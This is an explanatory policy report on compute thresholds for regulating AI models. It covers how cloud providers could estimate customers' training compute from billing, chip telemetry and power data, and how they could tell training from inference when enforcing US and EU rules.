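Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, also at 34% utilisation. They give no peak speed, but their estimate implies about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly two-thirds of the 989 trillion used here. At the full 989 trillion, 60,000 chips would need a utilisation of only 22%. The stated assumptions give the lower figure of 38,000 chips, and 60,000 is better read as a cautious estimate. A provider who screened only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss one who could finish the same run with 38,000.

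The 12,000,000 TPP threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s, is much lower than the thresholds for frontier training. At 34% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is a fiftieth of 10^26 and a fifth of the EU threshold of 10^25. They would need more than 12 years to reach 10^26.

The 38 H100s in the first row of the table fit in five ordinary servers. A provider with tens of thousands of chips would have no reason to examine such a small order, so the government could realistically have learned about a biological model at that threshold only from the developer's own report.

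### Why lawmakers count calculations

Lawmakers treat training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as a stand-in for what the model can do and how much harm it could cause. Heim and Koessler's defense of this practice starts with scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As training compute grows, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text or other data, falls predictably. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue aims their developers did not intend. They also attract more users, so a failure affects more people.

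Each step from compute to harm is weaker than the one before. The link between compute and loss comes from experiments. The link between loss and particular abilities is looser, since a small improvement in loss does not show whether a model has become better at poetry or at finding security holes. Harm also depends on who has access to the model and how well society can defend itself, which chip-hours don't measure. Heim and Koessler accept most of this, calling compute an imperfect proxy for risk and a better one for capability.

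Much of the case for training-compute thresholds is practical. Regulators can learn how much compute a model will use before training begins, while they can still ask for precautions, but they can't test its abilities until it is at least partly trained. Compute is also easy to calculate, and it rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold exempts small developers. The argument matters so much for know-your-customer rules because an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the compute figure without seeing the developer's code or data, whereas a provider has no comparable way to check the results of a safety test.

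Heim and Koessler also argue that developers will find a compute threshold hard to get around, because a developer who uses less computing gets a less capable model. This holds for a single developer using a fixed method, but not across developers. A company with better algorithms can match a rival's model with less computing, and one that trains on the output of someone else's stronger model can reduce its computing much further.

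### The case against compute thresholds

According to Heim and Koessler, the computer scientist Sara Hooker doubted in 2024 that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. They reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold and misdescribes the laws that already use one. They think a threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

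The reply works well for harmless models that the filter catches, because the developer has to notify an official and run some tests, which a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training can afford. It doesn't help with dangerous models that fall below the threshold, since nobody looks at them closely. Heim and Koessler leave some of these models to other laws. Egan and Heim had already conceded this limitation for cloud computing. They noted that small specialised models raised concerns about biochemical weapons in 2023, and that a threshold low enough to catch every such model would produce too much information to be useful.

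Better algorithms could make thresholds obsolete by weakening the link between compute and risk. Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. But officials have to use that time, because a threshold written into a statute can stay in force for years after the research behind it is outdated.

The filter argument supports a know-your-customer scheme better than a ban or a licence. Checking a large customer's identity is cheap and does the customer little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Under the November 2026 rule, the supplier needs a licence once the threshold is crossed, without any model being tested first. Heim and Koessler argue that compute alone should generally not decide the final safeguards, so by their reasoning this is a poor use of a threshold.

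Export officials answer that they are trying to limit the supply of computing itself, which TPP measures directly. But they still have to separate harmful from harmless uses of the same capacity, and the amount of computing is not enough to do that. The Bureau of Industry and Security in effect conceded this by exempting "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems need a lot of computing but, in the bureau's view, do not pose the same threat to national security.

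### What the figures catch in 2026

Egan and Heim expected a growing number of developers to cross their threshold after 2023, because the computing needed for leading models was doubling every six to twelve months. Leading developers now publish few details of their training runs, so any count of the models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations depends on outside estimates.

The amount of hardware gives a firmer idea. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its chips at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have passed 10^26 operations in about two days by using all of them at 34% utilisation. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers, would have needed less than six days. No company trains a model on all its chips, because most are busy with experiments or answering users. But a tenth of SpaceXAI's chips could still have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days,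 and a tenth of OpenAI's about 4.6 × 10^26.

Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the 10^26 threshold was meant to exclude existing models and cover the next generation. By 2026, all five leading developers can pass it with a small part of their hardware, so it no longer separates them from one another. It may still separate them from most other AI companies.

The EU threshold of 10^25 operations covers a much wider group than a threshold of 10^26. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $17 million and 10^26 about $165 million. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4 and argued that a company with that kind of budget could absorb the cost of compliance. A start-up that can spend $17 million on one training run may still not have a legal department.

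Two trends make a given ability cheaper to develop. Better hardware lowers the cost of each calculation. The H100, for example, is about three times as fast as the A100 at 16 bits. Better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed for the same result, and only this second trend lets more models with that ability fall below a threshold set in total operations. Suppose the number of operations needed for a particular ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today could then be matched in three years with 1.25 × 10^25. The newer model would have the ability that worried officials but would use only an eighth of the threshold amount. If each calculation also cost half as much by then, the bill would fall to a sixteenth, from $165 million to about $10 million.

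If the largest training runs kept growing at the historical rate of fourfold a year, they would be 64 times larger after three years. The same threshold would then cover many developers far behind the leaders, while missing models as capable as the ones it was written for.

### Reinforcement learning

Lawmakers and researchers chose these thresholds when nearly all of a model's training compute went into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then refined the model in a much shorter post-training stage. Heim and Koessler estimated that post-training usually used around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They recommended leaving it out when counting a model's training compute.

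They also argued that scaling laws described pre-training, so nobody had evidence for how a combined total related to capability. They added that measuring post-training would be impractical because many companies adapt the same model repeatedly after its release.

Leading developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning. They have a model attempt problems, such as programming tasks or proofs, and adjust its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. Where this takes a large share of the total computing, the argument that post-training is too small to matter fails. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning, its model exceeds 10^26 only if both stages count.

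The legal texts have held up better on this point than the advice. Recital 111 of the EU Act, an explanatory passage in its preamble, suggests counting all computing meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and producing artificial training data. The 2023 US order applied to the computing used to train a model, with no exception for later stages. Heim and Koessler's practical objection still holds for the many companies that adapt a model after its release, but the EU wording largely avoids it by counting only computing done before deployment.

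Even a complete count of training compute would understate the effect of post-training. According to Heim and Koessler, post-training improvements can raise a model's abilities by as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one trained with between 1 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations but without those improvements. Gains of this size can be large enough to cover the whole gap between the EU and US thresholds.

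Reinforcement learning also makes the cluster threshold less useful. Much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at tasks. A developer can do this in several data centres and send the results to a smaller central cluster that updates the weights. The 2023 order applied its threshold to machines in a single data centre, so it would have measured each site separately.

### Thresholds for inference

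A model can also become more useful after training ends. A user who lets it reason for longer, or has it make many attempts and keeps the best one, can get answers that it would not produce on a quick try. This extra computation does not count toward a training threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, however long the model spends on each problem.

The early proposals largely set inference aside. Egan and Heim left it out of their scheme, though they mentioned oversight of the computing used for deployment as a possible later tool. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the computing used for inference reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast, and that both matter if the model is capable of harm. They suggested that regulators could also set thresholds for the scale of a deployment, its use of customers' data, its access to the internet or physical equipment, and its ability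 to act with little supervision.

By a rough estimate, 760 H100s could run about 3,750 copies of a language model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time, with each copy writing 50 tokens per second. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which is 4 × 10^11 operations per token for a model of this size. Inference often leaves much of a chip's capacity unused, so the estimate assumes 10% utilisation, which gives a total of about 190,000 tokens per second.

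The November 2026 rule begins at a capacity that would take more than a decade to train a model at the 10^26 level but could run thousands of copies of a large model that somebody else had trained. The rule effectively includes a threshold for inference, because it counts chips regardless of how the customer uses them. The Bureau of Industry and Security appears to have intended this, since it says it is concerned about computing power that can be used to train or run advanced models, and it lists uses such as coordinated cyber-espionage and weapons development.

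A general inference threshold for domestic customers would be harder to justify. The customers using the most compute would be companies with popular products, and popularity is poor evidence of danger. A chatbot that helps millions of people with their homework may need far more chips than a small group of agents searching for weaknesses in a power grid. Heim and Koessler think training compute could be combined with the number of users, so that rules also cover the most widely used models. But a cloud provider does not know how many people use its customer's product, and nobody knows the number before the product is released.

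The most workable rule would have a regulator use tests to identify the few models whose abilities justify concern, then require providers to report customers who run them above a certain capacity. This would avoid flagging customers merely for running a busy chatbot. But providers usually cannot see which model is running, so they would have to rely on customers to declare it, and customers with something to hide would give a false answer.

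### Keeping the figures up to date

Nearly everyone who has proposed a compute threshold has also proposed revising it regularly. They disagree more about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can then reach the same capability with less compute. Egan and Heim, as well as Heim and Koessler, also give reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, or society may get better at dealing with attacks and failures. Cheaper compute also brings smaller companies above a fixed threshold, and each of them adds to the cost of oversight.

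Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on what it wants to know. To keep in touch with the leading developers, it should raise the threshold as their training runs grow, so that the list stays short. If it is worried about a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, it should lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to produce. A single threshold cannot do both, and the 2023 order partly addressed this by setting a much lower one for biological models.

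Some researchers would replace raw compute with "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training total for improvements in algorithms. Heim and Koessler accept that this would be a better proxy for risk, but it is much harder to measure, especially for cloud providers. A provider can count chip-hours but has no way of knowing that a customer has found a more efficient training method. Developers could report the adjusted figure themselves, but regulators would then lose the independent check that made compute attractive to them.

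A more modest approach would keep the provider's threshold simple and have officials change it on a fixed schedule. Each year, they could compare it with the largest known training runs and with the results of safety tests on models just below it. The threshold would be too high if a model at half that level turned out to have a dangerous ability, and probably too low if dozens of companies were above it and none of their models had caused concern. Providers would need notice of each change because they have to adjust their monitoring and may have promised capacity to customers years in advance.

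The 12,000,000 TPP threshold will also age, because faster chips make the same amount of computing cheaper and more common. A purchase that looks large in 2026 may be routine for a medium-sized business a few years later. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises industry to comment on the threshold itself.

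## Measuring how much computing a customer used

To apply a threshold set in total operations, a cloud provider must work out how many operations a customer has performed. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The bill shows chip-hours but not how much of the chips' capacity the customer used, so the provider has to assume or measure that share.

### Estimating from the bill

The basic calculation is:

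operations = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

The European Commission (2025) gives AI developers the same formula in its guidelines on the AI Act. It expects their estimates to be accurate to within 30%, and lets them calculate compute from the model's parameters and training tokens instead.

Suppose a customer rents 25,000 H100s for 90 days. The bill is for 54 million chip-hours, which could correspond to any of these totals:

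| Assumption | Operations |
|---|---|
| Every chip runs at its 16-bit peak all the time | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Every chip runs all the time at 40% utilisation | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| The chips run at 40% utilisation but stand idle a third of the time | 5.1 × 10^25 |

Based on the bill alone, the customer could have run almost 2 × 10^26 operations, but under either of the more realistic assumptions, it ran fewer than 10^26.

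Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate theoretical because it multiplies the chips' rated speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. It relies on billing data, which customers can hardly falsify. It is most useful for excluding from further checks any customer whose chips could not have reached the threshold even at full speed.

This only works if the provider uses the right peak speed. The H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the bill does not show which the customer used. At 40% of the 8-bit peak, the same 25,000 chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, above the threshold. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a cautious provider would have to calculate its upper limit from the 8-bit peak.

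### Measuring on the machines

An empirical estimate uses measurements from the hardware. Some come from counters inside the chips, others from the network and the power supply.

| Source | What the provider learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Number and type of chips, and hours rented | Whether the chips did anything |
| Chip counters | How much of each chip was working, and when | How much of the work went into a particular model |
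| Memory traffic | How fast data moved in and out of each chip's memory | The exact number of operations, since some programs do far more calculation on each piece of data than others |
| Network traffic inside the cluster | Which servers were working together | How much each of them calculated |
| Traffic to and from the outside | Whether machines elsewhere may have taken part | What those machines did |
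| Power draw | Whether the chips were working hard or resting | The number of operations, which does not rise in step with power |

Chip counters are the most direct source, but "utilisation" can mean several things. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool gives the share of time a chip is running any program. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026), a study of a university cluster, reports that the tool can show 100% when only one of an A100 chip's 108 processing units is working. The study used a different Nvidia measurement, which shows how many of the units are active.

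Even an active unit may be doing little arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that in some jobs the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so activity can stay high while the number of useful operations falls. Developers therefore prefer a stricter measure, model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into the calculations the model needs. The formula should use MFU, but developers calculate it from the model's size and the number of tokens it processes per second, and a cloud provider knows neither.

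Chip counters can also give too high a figure. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The chip performs those operations twice, but the European Commission does not require developers to count the repetition. Heim and colleagues therefore treat even an empirical estimate as an upper limit.

Collecting the data takes little processing power or storage. Sheinberg and colleagues took ten readings a second from every chip, using less than 1% of one processor core on each server. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, took one reading a second and needed at most 100 megabytes of storage per server per day. At that rate, the 3,125 eight-chip servers in the example would produce at most about 310 gigabytes a day, which is trivial for a company that runs 25,000 H100s.

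Access is a bigger problem than cost. Reading the counters may require a vendor's tool or privileged software on the server, and a customer who rents the whole machine may not allow either. The provider can still measure power and network traffic from outside the machine. Heim and colleagues want providers to explain in their terms of service what data they collect and how they use it, and say many providers already gather such data to keep their clusters working properly.

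### Reserved chips that stand idle

Customers pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them. A developer may reserve a cluster months before its model is ready to train, or keep spare servers to replace any that fail. Chips also sit idle while a job loads data or restarts after a fault.

Lei and colleagues measured how much of the time 756 chips in an academic cluster were active in February and March 2026. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the chips were active for 61% of the time. For 24% of the time they had no program loaded, often because the job was still downloading a model or preparing data. For the remaining 15%, a program was loaded but did almost nothing for stretches of at least five seconds.

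Such pauses are hard to see on a power meter. One of the chips, an Nvidia L40S, drew about 110 watts while a program was loaded but idle, and about 35 watts once the program had closed. A provider that treated 110 watts as evidence of computation would have counted operations that never happened.

People who write and test code interactively waste even more. According to *NotebookOS* (2025), chips reserved for interactive training sessions were idle more than 81% of the time, and nearly 70% of them went unused for the whole session. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) describes records from the Chinese company Alibaba in which whole chips also stood idle, for several reasons that included users' reservations.

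Averages for whole clusters are low too:

| Cluster | Average utilisation |
|---|---|
| University cluster, 319 chips, ten days in autumn 2024 (Sheinberg and colleagues) | 29% |
| University cluster, 219 chips, one week (*DeepShare* (2026)) | 19.8% |
| US research platform, over 1,400 chips (*The National Research Platform* (2025)) | 21.5%, rising to 31.4% after it introduced a reservation system for A100s |
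| Commercial clusters in earlier studies (cited in *DeepShare*) | 25% to 52% |

These figures are a poor guide to how busy a frontier developer keeps its chips. Universities run many small jobs, and 95% of the jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues recorded were requests for a single chip. Large jobs keep their chips much busier. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports a median utilisation of 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 servers in a Japanese cluster used to develop language models. That figure almost certainly measures how much of the time the chips were busy, because large training runs come nowhere near 98% of peak speed. It still suggests that one-third is a high estimate of the time chips sit idle during a large run. That estimate is more plausible for a customer's whole contract, which also covers preparation and gaps between runs.

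Whether a provider should count idle chips depends on the purpose of the rule. Idle hours should not count if officials want to know how large a model the customer has trained, but idle chips matter as much as busy ones if officials want to limit what the customer could do at short notice. The US rule of November 2026 counts capacity for this second reason. A customer close to a limit on operations also has a reason to claim that its chips were idle. The provider can't test that claim from the bill, but power use close to the cluster's maximum throughout the period would show that the chips were busy.

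### Utilisation in recent training runs

The 40% in the example is toward the high end of what developers have achieved. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on H100s at 38% to 43%, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Two developers that published figures in 2026 achieved about half that.

| Model | Chip | Utilisation | The 25,000-chip example at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | H100 | 38% to 43% | 7.3 to 8.3 × 10^25 |
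| EngGPT2, main training stage | A100 | 21% on average, 31% at best | 4.0 × 10^25 on average |
| Beam, main training stage | B300 | 21% in steady running, 18% including warm-up after restarts | 3.5 to 4.0 × 10^25 |

*EngGPT2* (2026) calculates its model's total training compute from chip-hours, much as a cloud provider would. The main stage took 235,000 A100-hours, which at 21% utilisation comes to 5.5 × 10^22 operations. At peak speed, the same hours would give 2.6 × 10^23, nearly five times as much. Utilisation fell to about 8% in a later stage, when the developers processed the data in a way that used the chips less efficiently.

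A chip can do a lot of work even at a low utilisation percentage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures utilisation against the B300's peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, more than twice that of an H100. At 21% utilisation, each B300 performed about 4.7 × 10^14 useful operations per second, more than an H100 does at 43%. A provider that applied one standard utilisation to every type of chip would therefore make large errors in estimating how much computing customers used.

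Two of the European Commission's eight worked examples start from chip-hours, and both assume 50% utilisation. In one, a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 21% utilisation the total would be about 2.8 × 10^23, a difference far larger than the 30% error the Commission allows. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring their own utilisation, but a provider working only from bills cannot.

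A provider can use a rough, high estimate of computing use to decide whose identity to check, but it needs measurements to report a customer for breaking a limit.

### Use charged to the wrong customer or to nobody

A provider can count chip-hours correctly but attribute them to the wrong customer, as happens when criminals take over someone's account. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig reported that attackers were using stolen cloud credentials to run commercial language models at the account holders' expense. It estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day, and in September 2024 it raised that estimate to more than $100,000 for the most expensive models. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over a scheme that used its customers' stolen credentials to generate images with OpenAI's models.

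Those thieves used finished models rather than renting chips to train their own, but $100,000 a day would rent about 2,100 H100s at $2 per chip-hour. Over 90 days that comes to $9 million, about a twentieth of the cost of 10^26 operations, and few companies would overlook such a bill for three months. Stolen accounts are therefore an unlikely way to train a frontier model, but a more realistic way to run somebody else's model on a large scale or train a small biological one. The 10^23 operations in the rescinded US threshold for biological models would cost about $165,000, less than two days of theft at that rate.

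Identity checks don't help here, because the account belongs to a real company that has passed them. A usage warning might help if it reaches someone at the company who can tell the provider that the work isn't the company's.

A scheme that counted only paid invoices would miss the computing used by fraudsters who open their own accounts and never pay. In April 2024, US prosecutors charged a Nebraska man with cheating two cloud companies out of more than $3.5 million of computing, which he used to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. He later pleaded guilty.

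Honest customers can also use far more computing than their invoices show. Cloud companies give free credits to start-ups and researchers, so the amount due may be zero after weeks of heavy use. A bundled contract may set one price for chips, storage and support, and a parent company may pay for several subsidiaries. A company that uses its own chips, as Google and Meta do, may issue no invoice.

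Ordinary billing errors are more likely to go uncorrected when they understate a customer's chip-hours, because a customer who is overcharged will complain but one who is undercharged may not. The provider has a financial reason to find the missing hours, unless the customer was using free credits or belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

Invoices for reserved chips can also show the wrong user. The National Research Platform fills spare capacity with low-priority jobs that it can interrupt when someone else needs the machines. If a commercial provider did this with chips that a customer had reserved but was not using, the invoice would list that customer even though the work belonged to another company.

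A provider can avoid most of these problems by counting chip-hours when it assigns the machines, before it applies any price or discount, and recording which legal entity ran the job. Heim and colleagues think every provider must already have internal systems that record use accurately. But no major provider publishes its exact procedures for assigning machines, measuring their use and invoicing customers, so outsiders can't tell how well those systems handle credits, subsidiaries or internal projects.

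### A customer's total is not one model

Developers use a lot of computing on work that never becomes part of the finished model, such as trying out designs on a small scale, runs that go wrong and are abandoned, and testing. In a 2023 footnote, Egan and Heim suggested that a developer's total could be roughly two to four times the computing used for the training run itself. That range may be too low for the largest companies. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024 went to experiments, which implies a ratio above two even before counting inference.

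If the customer with 25,000 H100s performed 7.7 × 10^25 operations, its final training run would account for 1.9 to 3.8 × 10^25 of them. If the chips were also idle for a third of the time, the range would be 1.3 to 2.6 × 10^25. The upper limit calculated from the bill, 1.9 × 10^26, is therefore five to 15 times the computing used in the final training run. An official who relied on that limit could expect a model above the old American threshold when the customer had trained one only somewhat above the European threshold of 10^25.

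People disagree about how much of the other work should count. The European Commission includes computing that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. The developer can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and research that only taught its staff something. It can also leave out the training of a larger model whose outputs it used to train the new one, a technique called distillation.

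In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting all the resources a developer uses to produce the final system, including those used on discarded branches and the larger "teacher" model. They would exempt openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. They warn that developers will exploit a narrow definition to make a model look small. For example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of training another DeepSeek model that served as a teacher. They had praised the Commission's draft for counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude these models.

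The broad definition suits cloud providers much better, because a customer's account total already includes the failures and experiments. Under the Commission's definition, only the developer knows enough to sort the customer's jobs into those that count and those that don't. But under the broad definition, a company running many unrelated small projects can look like one building a very large model. Neither definition helps a provider notice that a customer has paid another company for a teacher model's outputs.

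### When to warn

Egan and Heim's proposed warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold are meant to leave time for a full identity check before the customer reaches 100%. How much time they leave depends on the size of the cluster and on whether the provider counts at peak speed or at measured utilisation. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, the warnings would come on these days of the rental:

| Cluster and method | 50% warning | 80% warning | Threshold |
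|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 H100s, counted at peak | Day 23 | Day 37 | Day 47 |
| 25,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation | Day 59 | Day 94 | Day 117 |
| 100,000 H100s, counted at peak | Day 6 | Day 9 | Day 12 |
| 100,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation | Day 15 | Day 23 | Day 29 |

In the 90-day example, if the provider counted at peak speed, the customer would get both warnings and lose access on day 47 unless it had passed the check. At 40% utilisation, the customer would get only the 50% warning and would finish its contract at 77% of the threshold.

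With 100,000 chips, the 80% warning comes less than a week before the threshold under either method. That is enough time to check a passport, but probably not to trace the owner of a foreign holding company. For clusters of this size, the provider should estimate the total from the contract and finish verifying the customer before handing over the chips. Warnings during the rental are more useful for customers who start small and keep adding chips.

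Egan and Heim also expected few customers to come close to the threshold without passing it, since most would use either far less computing or far more. This is more plausible for a threshold of 10^26 operations than for the much lower European one.

Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total computing it has used. A customer that trains part of a model with one provider and then moves to another may never reach the threshold with either, but the providers could still tell from its rate of use that it was working on that scale.

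### Who could check the provider's meters

A regulator that relies on providers' figures needs some way to check them. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing providers, spot-checking them and keeping a register of who owns advanced chips. Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations.

A chip register would give inspectors a simple way to check whether a provider's records account for all its chips' time. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. If its records for customers, internal projects, maintenance and idle time add up to only 2 million, the missing 400,000 chip-hours are equivalent to about 16,700 chips running all day. Inspectors could do this check without seeing any customer's code or data.

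A regulator could also compare the provider's figures with the developer's. Suppose the customer in the example declares that it used its 54 million chip-hours to train one model with 10^25 operations. That implies a utilisation of about 5%, far below the average for any main training stage in the table above. The customer may have a good explanation, such as months of experiments or an idle cluster, and power and network records would help to check it. Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to file itemised reports that an auditor can check, which would make such comparisons easier.

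The comparison is much less useful if the provider and the developer belong to the same company or depend on each other financially. Both then gain from rapid progress, and Heim and colleagues think they would be unusually tempted to agree on false figures. The researchers want more outside scrutiny in these cases and, eventually, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

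In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Ansari (2026) found that, as of April 2026, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that companies reported themselves, and none had an independent technical way to verify them. The European Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them for breaking the rules. But these powers apply to companies that supply AI models, and the guidelines do not provide for inspections of a cloud company's meters. The American rule of November 2026 depends on how many chips a customer can access, so an inspector would mainly need to check contracts and equipment rather than measure use.

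Chips could in principle keep their own tamper-resistant count of the computing they do. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but Ansari notes that engineers designed them for finding faults and that people can reach them through the chip's built-in software. Researchers have proposed adding either a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything going in and out of the chip, or thousands of tiny circuits that use up a licensed allowance as the chip works. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

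## Telling training from inference without reading customer data

A count of operations does not show what they were for. The customer with 25,000 H100s could have spent its 90 days training one large model, training dozens of small ones or using a model to answer the public's questions, and the bill would have been the same. Only training one large model is likely to take a model over a threshold for training compute. A provider that has to report large training runs therefore needs to work out what kind of task is running, which is called workload classification.

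The rescinded US order of 2023 depended on telling training from inference, because it called for providers to report foreign customers' training runs. The US rule of November 2026 is based on the number of chips, whatever they are used for, but its exemption for commercial recommender systems still depends on what the customer runs.

According to Heim and colleagues, providers look at a customer's code and data only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law requires it. Providers therefore can't routinely read the code to tell training from inference, though that would be the obvious method. Developers would resist giving them more access, because code, data and weights are their most valuable secrets and the provider may be a competitor, as Google is to Meta.

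### What a provider can see from outside

When a developer pre-trains a large model, thousands of chips work on the same set of weights. At each step, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then exchange results before starting the next step. In inference, a much smaller group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and answers requests independently of the other groups. These two ways of working look different from outside:

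| Signal | Large pre-training run | Large inference service |
|---|---|---|
| Number and wiring of chips | Tens of thousands on one fast network | Many separate groups, possibly in several data centres |
| Steadiness of use | Fairly constant for weeks | Rises and falls with demand |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular, across the whole cluster | Mostly within each group |
| Traffic to the internet | Little | A constant stream of questions and answers |
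| Power | Rises and falls in a regular rhythm | Irregular |

Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to show the first four of these patterns. Six cloud companies, large and small, told them in interviews that providers often collect such data already. The wiring is the earliest clue because it is specified in the contract.

Power use rises and falls during training because the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model in which calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each step and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. The whole cluster follows this cycle together, roughly once a second, so a meter on the building's power supply could detect it.

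None of these signs is conclusive. A company that runs a model over millions of archived documents also keeps its chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet. Kimpson and colleagues warn that such batch inference can produce a power cycle similar to training's. Some scientific simulations also need large, tightly connected clusters.

### A four-step process

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could combine these signals with what the customer says:

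1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at reasonable cost and speed. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise.
2. It runs or simulates known workloads on each configuration and records the measurements, labelled with the type of work. Providers with similar hardware could pool their data.
3. It sets thresholds by hand, such as a minimum number of chips with constant use, or trains a classifier, a program that learns from the labelled examples to sort new ones.
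4. It verifies the identity of any customer who has or wants one of these configurations, and asks the customer to declare the intended work. It then compares the declaration with the measurements and investigates if they disagree or the result is unclear.

The second step could be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a one-day rehearsal on 25,000 chips costs $1.2 million, and the provider may have to repeat it for each new generation of hardware. Simulation is cheaper, but it can leave out the faults and unusual behavior of real customers.

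The fourth step makes the process more workable because the provider only has to judge whether a specific claim is plausible, rather than identify a job from nothing. If a customer says that 8,000 chips are serving a chatbot, but the chips are equally busy at noon and at four in the morning and exchange little data with the internet, the provider has a good reason to ask why. The customer may be using them to process an archive of documents.

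### The MIT experiment

Much of the early evidence came from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released measurements from 3,430 labelled jobs on Nvidia V100 chips and invited others to classify them. Each sample records seven measures, including chip use, memory use, temperature and power, over about 60 seconds. Their best results were 93% of samples correctly identified from the middle of a job but only 83% from the first minute, possibly because loading data looks much the same whatever the model. According to Heim and colleagues, a later study led by Matthew Weiss, one of the same researchers, reached 95% on these data across ten model architectures.

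The 95% figure has limited relevance to regulation because the classifier did not have to tell training from inference. All the labelled jobs were training runs, and the classifier had to identify which kind of neural network each one was training, such as one that recognises images or one that processes text.

Heim and colleagues give three other reasons why the result may not carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They also tested few types and sizes of hardware. And even a 5% error rate may be far too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

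### Tests on current chips

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves can distinguish training from inference and other work. They took nine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest.

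They also left each model of chip out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on that model. Accuracy stayed above 99%, which suggests that a provider might not have to retrain the classifier for every new chip. But their largest machine had eight chips, so the result may not hold for clusters of 10,000.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a single H200 chip from outside, with a sensor around its power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. The most recognisable moment was the weight update, which happens in training but not in inference.

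An outside sensor is most useful when the inspector does not trust the company that runs the data centre, since that company controls the software that reports the chip's own readings. This is the case when a developer owns its chips. A cloud provider checking an ordinary customer has less need for an outside sensor.

Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training from the power use of a whole facility. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data and wrongly flagged 1% of cases without a large run. They simulated all the data because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. The method also works only for training in which all the chips move from step to step together.

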